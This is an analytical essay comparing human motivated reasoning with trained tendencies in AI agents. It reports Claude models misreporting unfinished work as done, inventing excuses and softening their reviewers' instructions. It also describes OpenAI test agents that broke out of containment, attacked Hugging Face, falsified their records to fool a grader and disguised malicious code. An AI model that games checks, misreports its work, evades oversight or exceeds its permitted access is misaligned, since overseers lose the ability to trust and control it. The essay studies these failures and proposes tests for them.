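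The GPT-4o experiments show that the model's stated opinions depend heavily on what it has just read or written, and that the wording of the request also affects them. The experiments did not measure anything corresponding to the discomfort in dissonance theory, and the model gained nothing by changing its rating.

### Tasks that need a plan

Of all these experiments, Howe and Carroll's comes closest to showing a motive, because training gave the models a tendency that their later instructions opposed. But in every case the model could act on its tendency by giving a single answer, without having to gather information, get past an obstacle or carry out a plan over many steps.

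Models may also reason differently when a task is hard. Howe and Carroll note that their models didn't need the chain of thought to reach an answer, and that other work has found written reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Do models say what they learn* makes a similar point, citing a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that advanced models that learned to exploit serious flaws in coding tasks usually described what they were doing in their reasoning. A tendency that relied on long planning might therefore be easier to see in a model's written reasoning than a simple preference for Canadians.

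The same write-up describes a two-step experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that comes a little closer to planning. A model first had to rewrite a loan applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, which a detector enforced. The model then had to decide on the loan using only the rewritten profile. Because training rewarded decisions that matched nationality, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably than those of the other, which let it infer nationality from the profile at the second step.

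The model took a first step that was useful only because of what came later, and in doing so got around a restriction. But training had repeatedly rewarded this pair of steps, so when the model met the restriction, it didn't need to work out a way around it. Together, the experiments are good evidence that training and prompts can bias a model's answers and the justifications it writes for them. They don't show a narrow tendency making use of a model's general ability to plan.

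## Records of AI agents at work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs, reading the results and choosing what to do next, often for hours without supervision. This work requires planning, so records of it could show whether a trained tendency uses a model's general abilities. But nobody assigned the tendencies at random or changed one thing at a time, so the records are better evidence of what agents do than of why they do it.

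### Unfinished work presented as finished

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research gives detailed observations, drawn mostly from his own work with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt anything and ran no new tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually changed how the program ran, it said it hadn't.

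The old versions did remain, and keeping them does help compatibility, much as the drinker really was out of toothpaste. But the report misled Greenblatt by presenting a gap in the work as a design choice.

He describes many similar cases. A model ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. Another built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neat sample without comment, but when he asked if there were any issues, it named the problem at once. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially where the omission was hard to notice. Their reports listed at length what they had done.

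### Excuses for stopping

Greenblatt tried to stop the models from finishing early by giving them rules. He first told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping, but it often ignored this instruction. He then gave it a checklist to complete before it finished, and had it ask a second AI to review the work. When the reviewer said something was missing, the model cited time constraints that didn't exist, or said it was leaving the matter for future work.

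Next, he set up the software so that the model could stop only by writing a particular sentence, which said roughly that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. The model sometimes wrote this sentence when it wasn't true. It also worked through part of the checklist, fixed some of the problems and skipped the rest. If he gave it a budget, it used the budget as a reason to finish early. He had to close these loopholes one by one.

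This is a lot like a drinker who never enters a bar on a weekday and so starts planning for Saturdays. But each evasion took only one step, so a model that had only learned to wrap up long tasks might produce whatever closing remark its instructions still allowed, without looking for loopholes.

When the models launched reviewers themselves, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to much less critical reviews. This could be better evidence of planning, because weakening a review in advance is useful only if the reviewer might otherwise find problems. Greenblatt tentatively offers a simpler explanation, that a general habit of playing down problems carried over into the instructions. He could test this by having a model commission reviews of its own careless work, its own careful work, and another model's careless work. If it asked for a gentle review only of its own careless work, habit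 would be a less likely explanation.

Greenblatt also suspects, with less confidence, that the models avoid tests that might reveal a flaw. They tended to run narrow tests they were likely to pass, and did surprisingly little to check whether a whole program worked, even when he asked them to. If he is right, the models do what Byrnes and Alexander describe in people, who avoid bad news by choosing where to look. But he thinks the models may just be poor at this sort of testing.

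### Whether the models knew

Greenblatt suspected that the models already knew because they admitted it so quickly, but an admission shows only that a model can find the truth when asked. A student who hands in an essay without rereading it can often spot a mistake as soon as the teacher asks if there are any. The question is also a clue, since people rarely ask whether a job is finished unless they doubt it. Asking the same question after tasks the model had completed would show how much of the admission was a response to the user's doubt.

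The failed script is stronger evidence, because the model had just read the error messages when it reported success. But it may have given them too little weight, as a person can read a warning and carry on. For Pinker, self-deception requires that an accurate representation control what the rest of the mind learns, which is much harder to establish from a transcript.

Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly, clearly and in an obviously intentional way. This is hard to reconcile with the false completion sentence, which he elsewhere calls a lie. The model may have treated the sentence as a password, since writing it let the model stop. That would make the sentence less like an ordinary lie, but also make the safeguard useless.

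When Greenblatt questioned one model about its invented time constraints, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to exit and agreed that this was bad behaviour. He gives this confession little weight because he doubts that the model can observe its own workings well enough for its answer to be much better than another AI's guess from the same transcript. The confession could itself be a rationalization, produced because the question suggested it.

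### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt attributes all this to apparent-success-seeking, which he says comes from "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning, not hostile goals. He thinks much of the behaviour comes from a mix of motivations that scored well in training, and he doubts the models have a single, coherent idea of looking successful. He says he is guessing and doing some psychologizing.

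Part of the behaviour has a more mundane explanation. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Opus 4.5 had room for 200,000 tokens and often finished just before it ran out. If running out of room in training led to failure, the model could have learned to finish in time. But Opus 4.6 had room for a million tokens and tended to start cutting corners at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. A shortage of room also wouldn't explain why the reports didn't mention what was missing.

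Some of the failures may be due to lack of ability. A model that replaces a hard problem with an easier one may not understand that the easier one is worthless. Greenblatt often can't tell which explanation is right. A drive explains the most when the mistakes consistently make the work look better, because a merely careless model should sometimes forget to mention a success or report a failure that didn't happen. Greenblatt says he virtually never saw the models volunteer doubts about the quality of their own work.

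His experience is also unusual because he gave the models very difficult tasks that were hard to check, and often let them run for long periods in a system where one agent assigns work to others. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, oversold its work less. On certain kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, far more than Opus 4.5. But he had started giving the models different tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model was worse.

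Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year, by April 2027, the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about 45% that it would have virtually disappeared. Both forecasts concern tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

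Greenblatt hadn't used Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. From public documents, he guessed that it was somewhat better behaved in general but could do worse things at its most extreme. He noted that when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

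### The Hugging Face incident

Impossible tasks also contributed to a much more serious incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without some of its usual safeguards.

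Greenblatt took part in the investigation with two METR staff members, so it isn't entirely independent of his earlier essay. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR took no payment, but it says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting choices.

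The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had put a harmless-sounding description on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but couldn't rule that out. Because of these problems, METR's counts are only rough. Greenblatt had found the same gullibility in reviewers a few months earlier, with models from another company.

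### What the agents wrote

Each agent had to break into a test program using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out the expected answers by other means, but they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it.

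METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions for about 30%. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the aim as finding solutions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most agents had both motives and METR often found them hard to separate.

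The agents wrongly assumed that the grader would check how they got their answers, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers. Wishful thinking would have led them to assume that the grader was lenient, so it doesn't explain this mistake, which was their most important one.

Many agents recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed. But it ran this search on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so we don't know what proportion of the agents understood that the attack was not part of their task.

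Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Another objected to an agent's proposal to email a researcher asking for access to a dataset, because it considered this a form of manipulation. The objection succeeded, although both agents were using a system that others had already broken into.

A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no user to notify. None looked for another way to report what was happening.

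METR also found one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads, judged that the other agent might be after hidden records, and decided to stay away. It treated the other agent's conduct as a warning, whereas the agent that wrote "peers doing it" treated what other agents did as a reason to join. OpenAI allowed only a paraphrase of the refusing agent's reasoning.

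### Motivated reasoning or knowing rule-breaking

If motivated reasoning drove the attack, we would expect the agents to find reasons why it was useful or acceptable and to neglect reasons against it. Some passages in the records fit this. Agents often had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. One of the main coordinators reasoned that records of other agents' attempts might contain something new even if every attempt had failed. Another agent, in METR's paraphrase, noted that no one on the message board had prohibited using some stolen credentials, although the other agents had no authority to permit it. The agents that saw no way to alert a human gave up looking very quickly, but spent days looking for ways to fool the grader.

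But an agent isn't deceiving itself about whether an act is allowed if it writes that the act is out of scope and then does it. It is like a drinker who knows that one drink will become five and goes out anyway. Its reasoning could still be biased on another point, such as whether an impossible task excuses the act. The written reasoning may not show everything that influenced the decision, but an agent inventing a justification would have little reason to admit that the act was out of scope.

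The explanation that the agents knowingly broke rules fits these admissions better, and it also accounts for their attempts to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying these records, and about 7% succeeded in small experiments. They wrote openly that they wanted to fool the grader. In the cases METR saw, no agent said it was altering its records to deceive humans, although a few agents separately disguised malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

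This was deliberate deception, but it only partly fits the definition of scheming. The agents planned to hide their cheating from an automatic overseer, but described the plan in a chain of thought that human overseers could read. METR doesn't know why the agents seemed to assume that the grader would ignore their chain of thought. Calling the behaviour knowing rule-breaking also doesn't explain why the rules had so little influence on them.

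### Following the other agents

The agents may have followed one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The proportion rose quickly from about 20% after one agent had shown a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 25 of the 100 agents in its sample as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others.

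Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. After others urged it to go ahead, one agent with a large budget left agreed to an experiment that would end its run. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Like many of the volunteers, it assumed the grader would reject its work anyway, so it may not have thought it was giving up much. Still, this behaviour is hard to explain as apparent-success-seeking if that means each agent wants its own work to look successful.

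The 90% figure exaggerates how readily agents in general would join. These agents were already using a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and most were trying to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them, though many of the others may never have found the board.

The agents were also copies of just two models, working on similar tasks, so a hundred of them could react in the same way to the same news without imitating one another. Imitation could explain why the attack grew so quickly but not why it began, because the first agent to look for a way into Hugging Face had no other agent to copy.

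### Persistence and weak restraint

The remaining possibility is that the agents pursued their tasks in the ordinary way and had too little restraint. OpenAI provides most of the evidence for this, which METR didn't check. It trained the research model to be highly persistent, and found that its models rarely gave up on any task in the test. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% of them. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore

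(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents naturally ask for help when they are stuck, so this ratio tells us more about why they used the board than about why they joined the attack. OpenAI also found that agents working on harder tasks, or reasoning for longer, could be more likely to take part in both.

The 22% is lower than the 30–40% of tasks that the test's creators consider impossible. This may be because models had already obtained correct answers to some impossible tasks by cheating, and a grader that checked only the answer would have accepted them.

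OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without access to the original, found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. Another had to set a particular time on a post on a mock social media site, but the site didn't allow this, so the agent gave itself control of the underlying system and changed the time. Both agents were rewarded. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. As in Howe and Carroll's experiment, training had rewarded something that later instructions ruled out.

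OpenAI also tested how often agents break into systems outside their task when they have the instructions and software used in its products. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate under the conditions used to test research models. If the result holds up, the agents were able to follow the limits, but the test conditions did little to make them. Greenblatt's instructions did much less to prevent early stopping, perhaps because an agent can find many excuses for finishing early but few for breaking into another company. But OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

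Weak restraint accounts for more of the evidence than motivated reasoning does. It explains why impossible tasks mattered so much, why agents could describe the rules accurately while breaking them, and why operating conditions might make such a difference. Investigators could test this by restarting copies of an agent from just before it joined and changing one thing at a time. Removing the other agents' messages would show how much it was following them. Giving it an easy way to alert a human would show whether it had really lacked one or only used this as an excuse. METR couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated, but similar tests could use GPT-5.6 Sol.

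The incident provides much stronger evidence of competent planning than Greenblatt's observations do. The agents divided up work, passed on notes when their time was running out, and weighed risks. One abandoned a plan to tamper with the grader after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result. They did all this to pass the test without solving the task as intended, although their instructions had ruled that out.

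But a wish to pass the test is hardly a narrow drive, since training rewards success on nearly every task. The agents were more like a salesman who falsifies his figures to meet his manager's target than like the drinker. A closer match would be an agent that kept to its instructions in most respects while its planning served one tendency that conflicted with them. The agent that wouldn't delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials shows that some restraint could survive during the attack, but not that a separate drive had overcome the rest.

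## Which differences in architecture and training weaken or strengthen the parallel

People and language models acquire their tendencies in different ways and work under different limits. Some of these differences make a tendency less likely to bias a model's conclusions. Others affect whether the tendency could direct the model's planning, and some make the problem worse in models than in people.

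### Scoring thoughts as they occur

In Byrnes's account, a person's brain scores each thought as it occurs, and the score affects whether the thought continues. Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's weights during training, but the model normally receives no reward while in use. This seems to weaken the parallel for both claims. Without a running score, nothing would cut short an unwelcome thought or keep the model searching for a way to get a particular result.

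But a model may compute a running score of its own. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in several fairly small models. They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will end up with the correct answer if it carries on from there. If another paragraph changes this value from *V*₁ to *V*₂, the prediction error is roughly

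δ = *V*₂ − *V*₁.

A paragraph that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% has a δ of +0.5, while one with a serious mistake has a negative δ. Dopamine neurons signal a similar difference between expected and actual reward.

Probes could estimate the value from less than 1% of the activations in a layer, though only moderately well before the model had written anything. Another small set of activations carried information about δ. In one example, an activation rose sharply when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical error.

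The researchers then zeroed the 1% of activations most informative about value in one layer of a Qwen model. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing a random 1% had almost no effect. Zeroing the value activations changed the model's recall of facts by less than four percentage points, so these activations seem to matter mainly for reasoning.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the activations they chose may overlap with unusually large ones. In another layer, they removed activations that a standard method ranks as important without using reward, and accuracy fell to 48.2%. Removing the value activations in that layer lowered accuracy more, but part of that drop may have had nothing to do with reward.

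So a model may have a running score even without an outside reward. But in people, valence controls which thoughts continue, whereas a model could predict that its answer will be wrong without changing course. The signal also tracked correctness, as an accuracy goal would. To produce motivated reasoning, it would have to track something else, such as a grader's approval. Researchers could train a model with a grader that accepts one kind of wrong answer, then check whether the signal tracks the grader's score or the answer's correctness.

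Xu and colleagues also used the δ signal to guide a search among possible next steps. A system that worked this way would be closer to Byrnes's account, because a score would determine which lines of thought it continued.

### Imagining failure without disliking it

Byrnes thinks people are reluctant to look for flaws in their own plans because imagining failure is unpleasant. A reader of his essay doubted that an AI would have this problem, because it could have adjustable settings for evaluating thoughts and could run one simulation inside another. The reader argued that people can't easily change how they evaluate a thought to suit the occasion, and can't lose themselves completely in an imagined situation because ancestors who did would probably have been killed by predators.

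Byrnes understood a reader to suggest that an AI could separate imagining failure from planning. An AI designing a widget might then treat "and then the widget breaks" as a success when looking for flaws and as a failure when choosing a design. He didn't rule this out, but guessed with low confidence that it wouldn't work.

Byrnes gave two reasons against separating the two activities. People may often do both at once in a complicated mixture, and this may be an important ability. For example, someone planning a garden party might think of rain and move the tables under a tree in the same moment. An agent also has to decide how much time to spend on each activity, so it needs a common measure of their value. Byrnes would rather have the AI learn habits of checking its own plans, as careful people do. He considers such habits an imperfect but good enough remedy, and he suspects that a successful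 separation would have almost the same result.

His second reason doesn't seem decisive. A company pays its designers and its red team from the same budget, but the red team still enjoys finding flaws. Developers could similarly assign a second copy of a model to find problems. This would reduce the bias only if the first copy couldn't influence the review, and Greenblatt's models sometimes wrote instructions that made their reviewers less critical.

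Byrnes also doubts that a system could do innovative science at a human level without being able to apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking. If he is right, developers can't avoid the bias by building capable systems that lack this ability. Agents that choose which files to read and which tests to run already have it to some degree.

### Excuses learned from human text

Language models learn from text in which people often make excuses. A model that says it is "leaving this for future work" may have learned that reports tend to end this way. When a person writes this, we usually suspect they have something to excuse, but a model could write it without any such motive. Excuses are therefore weaker evidence of biased judgement in a model than in a person, though this doesn't make the bias itself less likely. If training does give a model a bias, the model can justify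 the results with the many excuses it has learned.

If models simply copied human motivated reasoning, they should respond to the same cues as people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested this by repeating four political studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. The experimenters told some that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinions. The first instruction gave people a directional goal and made them agree more with their party. The second gave them an accuracy goal but didn't change their opinions.

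The models' answers did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four studies. The researchers measured how similarly people and models ranked the conditions, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The highest figure for any model across the four studies was 0.53, and some were negative. The researchers could not make several comparisons because models gave too few usable answers.

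One explanation is that the models had no party loyalty, so asking them to justify their affiliation had little effect. Models that Dash and colleagues gave political personas did show partisan bias. However, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic details in one of the studies, and report that this extra test supports their main finding. At the least, learning from human text doesn't seem to make a model react to every motivational cue as a person would. Further training may have to supply the directional goal, as it did in Howe and Carroll's experiments.

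### Checkable answers and persuasive ones

When training uses an automatic test that runs a model's program, the model gets no reward for believing that a broken program works. This kind of training should make wishful errors less common, but a grader who judges by appearance can have the opposite effect.

Suppose a model has failed at a task. It scores 0.2 for admitting this, 1 if it presents the failure as a success and the grader believes it, and 0 if the grader doesn't. If the grader catches such reports with probability *c*, the misleading report scores more on average when

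1 − *c* > 0.2.

A misleading report earns an average reward of 0.01 when a test catches 99% of such reports, so training favours admitting the failure. When a busy reader catches only half of them, the average reward is 0.5, and training favours the misleading report.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence of this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval or on a program that predicts it. After this training, people evaluating the model's programs made mistakes 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and were more likely to accept wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

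These results concern what evaluators believed, and a model can learn to persuade others without biasing its own judgement. Grading by appearance therefore strengthens the parallel with the salesman more clearly than with the drinker. But if the model later relies on its own persuasive report, the report may mislead it too.

Training on checkable rewards may build the abilities that a bad tendency would recruit. To pass a difficult test, a model may have to make long plans, notice obstacles and keep an accurate record of what has worked. The same training could therefore make a model less prone to wishful thinking but more dangerous if such a tendency gained control of its planning. It could also reward cheating if the check had a flaw, as happened when OpenAI's agent copied the hidden software.

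### Excuses that a model reads again

A drinker may forget by morning the excuse he gave himself for drinking, but an AI agent's excuse usually stays in the text it is working from, where it can affect every later step and other copies of the agent may read it. This could make a small bias last much longer in a model than in a person, even if no motive sustains it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later work. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. If "apple" was worth 12 and "chair" −5, the total after both would be 7. They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked its answer on the hundredth turn. They counted that answer as correct if the model added the new number properly,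 even if the previous total was wrong.

The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more new errors it made. This happened in larger models too. The researchers suggest that models learn in pre-training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. Asking the models to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem, but removing the earlier answers from the text reduced it.

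To see how this could build up, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of cutting a corner at each step until it first does so and excuses it. With the excuse in front of it, the chance rises to 10% at every later step. Over *n* steps, if the chances are *a* before the first excuse and *b* afterwards, the expected number of corners it cuts is

*F* + *b* · (*n* − *F*/*a*), where *F* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

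*F* is the probability that the system cuts at least one corner, and the part in brackets is the average number of steps that follow the first cut corner. Over 100 steps, the expected number of cut corners is 0.63 + 0.10 × 36.6, or about 4.3, compared with 1 if excuses had no effect. An overseer might see the later lapses as signs of persistent intent, although the calculation produces them without assuming a motive.

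But Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. They also had no access to their earlier reasoning, which may have helped them start afresh. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a simpler task, adding one to a written counter, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had not. It also cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover.

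An excuse may last longer than a wrong total because it gives the model a reason to carry on. An agent that has written that it kept the old functions for compatibility may not reconsider them, even if it thinks carefully about each new step. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks, warns that agents reuse flawed intermediate work and that repeatedly reviewing their own work may entrench an early bias. None of this research measured how long an excuse lasts. Developers can delete a model's excuse, a remedy people don't have for their own.

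### Limits on a drive

Human drives usually have limits. A meal removes hunger for a few hours, a tired drinker may go home, and severe addiction can damage the abilities a person needs to get the drug. A language model can run out of room for text, but it doesn't get tired, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. These differences mostly concern recruitment, and they make it more worrying in models. But a model has no withdrawal symptoms, and we have no evidence that its trained tendencies grow stronger when unsatisfied, as hunger does.

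A 2026 proposal would create a limit by giving AI systems some of what they want. Suppose an AI mostly wants to help but also wants a high score. The proposal compares the desire for a high score to hunger, which a good person can feel but which would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat. The AI's developers could guarantee it a high score unless they caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe methadone to people dependent on heroin.

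To find out what the AI wants, developers would offer it choices between a certain payment and a gamble, then actually pay. The reasoning behind the deal is simple. Let 1 be the most the AI could get from its preference, *u* what the developers offer, and *c* the AI's confidence that they will pay. If it tries to take control and fails, it gets nothing. An AI that cared only about this preference would try only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfied

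*p* > *c* · *u*.

If the AI was sure it would get only 0.3 by cooperating, it would rebel once its chance of success exceeded 30%. If the developers offered 0.99 and the AI was 90% confident that they would keep their promise, it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 89%.

The proposal acknowledges several problems. An AI that is sure of a high score might work less hard, and training it to work harder might make it want more. It might doubt the developers' promise or be overconfident about its chances. If it also had a lesser wish for power, satisfying its wish for a high score could leave the wish for power to drive its behavior. The AI might also refuse to say what it wants. In the proposal's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, although in one trial it chose a $50 donation to charity.

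The calculation also assumes that the AI weighs pros and cons consistently, which people with strong cravings often don't. A first drink can make a drinker want a second. If an AI's tendency worked like this, satisfying it might not help.

### Shallow impulses

Some complicated behaviour needs very little planning. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that squirrels bury nuts without knowing that this will feed them in winter. An urge to bury nuts was easier to evolve than a brain that could plan for winter. The few studies they mention found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Similar studies found that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced.

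Yudkowsky and Soares think that language models flatter people because training reinforced a shallow impulse. Such an impulse would distort what a model said about a user's essay, but it wouldn't lead the model to plan how to keep the user away from harsher critics. The possibility that a drive is only a shallow impulse therefore weakens the case that it would recruit the model's planning, but has little effect on the case that it would bias the model's output.

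They still expect shallow drives to influence the goals of much more capable systems. A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find nourishing food before anyone understood nutrition. People now use chemistry, agriculture and advertising to satisfy the same taste, so an old, simple drive can shape how people use abilities that developed later. Not every reflex has this effect. For example, people blink when something comes towards their eyes, but they don't make plans to blink more often.

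*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes how an AI could develop something like human weakness of will. Training might first produce quick reflexes for a task and later add a planning part. Because the planning part would start out worse than the reflexes at most things, the AI would learn to rely on the reflexes. If training stopped before the AI had fully shifted to relying on planning, the reflexes might still sometimes override the planning part.

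Weakness of will in this sense doesn't require a drive to recruit planning. A dieter who finishes an open packet of crisps while reading has given in without planning anything, and an AI could similarly act on a tendency that doesn't direct its planning.

The proposal to satisfy AI preferences suggests an AI version of the devaluation test, which distinguishes habitual from goal-directed behavior in rats. Developers could guarantee an agent full marks for an honest report, whether or not it finished the task, and see whether it still oversold its work. If it stopped, it had probably been overselling to get the marks. If it continued, it was more likely acting from habit, unless it doubted the promise or wanted something other than marks. According to the proposal, some cheating is probably a habit that rewards wouldn't remove.

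### Testing a model with and without the tendency

Researchers can train a tendency into one copy of a model and leave it out of another, which they can't do with a drinker. They can also ask the same model a question with and without a hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, or restart an agent from just before it made an excuse. These comparisons make both claims easier to test, but being able to run them doesn't make either claim more likely to be true.

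To test for recruitment, researchers could give both copies a program with a flaw that only a particular check would reveal. Avoiding the check would take several steps that neither copy had practised. If 30% of runs with the tendency completed those steps, compared with 2% of runs without it, the tendency would probably be directing planning. They would also have to give both copies ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, in case the training had made one a better planner in general.

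Comparing two copies of a model could still mislead. Training can affect more than the behaviour it targets, so the copies may differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. If developers try to remove a tendency by penalising it, the model may learn to show it only when it expects no one to notice. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently in real work.

### What the parallel predicts

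If the human case is a good guide, models should be more biased where their work is hard to check. People can stay wrong about politics for decades, but they rarely fool themselves about things they can easily check, such as whether they packed an umbrella. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that hints influenced models more on common-sense questions than on algebra, which fits this prediction, though the models may just have been less sure of the common-sense answers. Training on checkable work could make the prediction wrong if it taught a model habits of honest checking that carried over to other tasks. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing equally difficult tasks that are easy or hard to check, and counting both the mistakes that make the work look better and those that make it look worse. The prediction would fail if flattering mistakes on the hard-to-check tasks were no more common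 than unflattering ones, or no more common than flattering mistakes on the easy-to-check tasks.

Rewarding accuracy should reduce the bias. It did for people in Zimmermann's experiment, although larger prizes had no clear effect on the debaters. With models, promising a reward in the prompt is different from using one in training. A promise may have no effect, because a model in use usually receives no reward and may not respond to the promise as a person would. Training is a better test. One of Byrnes's readers suggested training AIs to do well in forecasting tournaments, and Byrnes liked the idea as one part of an AI's motivation. If a model became much better at forecasting elections but stayed just as overconfident about its own projects, that would be evidence against the prediction, at least for rewards earned in a different field.

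A model should often admit a problem when asked about it directly. People can judge a study more fairly when asked how they would have judged it if the result had been the opposite, and Greenblatt's models admitted unfinished work when he asked. But training could also teach a model to deny problems if graders marked it down for admitting them. The question also hints that something is wrong, so a model might report flaws in sound projects too. If it reported a flaw in 90% of faulty projects and 85% of sound ones, its admissions would tell us little. The prediction would fail if admissions were rare even when the fault was clear from the model's own log.

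Written excuses should make a bias last. Debaters kept most of their bias after hearing the other side, perhaps because they still remembered their own arguments. The effect could be weaker in models that reason afresh at each step, as the Qwen3 models did. To test this, an experimenter could let an agent write an excuse, copy the agent, and delete the excuse from half of the copies before they continue. If both halves cut corners equally often, the excuse probably wasn't sustaining the behaviour. If the copies with the excuse cut more corners, the experimenter could give the same excuse to a model without the tendency. If the excuse increased corner-cutting just as much in that model, this would suggest that the text alone was enough to produce the effect.

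The remaining prediction, about recruitment, is that when developers block the usual way of satisfying a tendency, a model should look for another, and a more capable model should find better ones. The drinker does this when he turns from weekdays to Saturdays. The prediction would fail if the tendency was only a habit, so that the model kept trying the blocked route or gave up. It would also fail if a more capable model had an equally strong tendency and planned better on ordinary tasks, but was no better at finding ways around the block.

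### The argument from human desires to an AI drive

The argument that an otherwise cooperative AI could have a local drive that commands its general planning depends on five premises:

1. A person can sincerely hold an overall aim while a desire that conflicts with it directs skilful planning, without any decision to deceive.
2. The desire does this by using general abilities that also serve the person's other aims, so it doesn't need planning abilities of its own.
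3. Training can give an AI a tendency that conflicts with its instructions while leaving it cooperative in most other respects.
4. The AI has general planning abilities, and the tendency can direct them in situations that training did not rehearse.
5. The AI's other tendencies and its overseers don't always stop the resulting plan.

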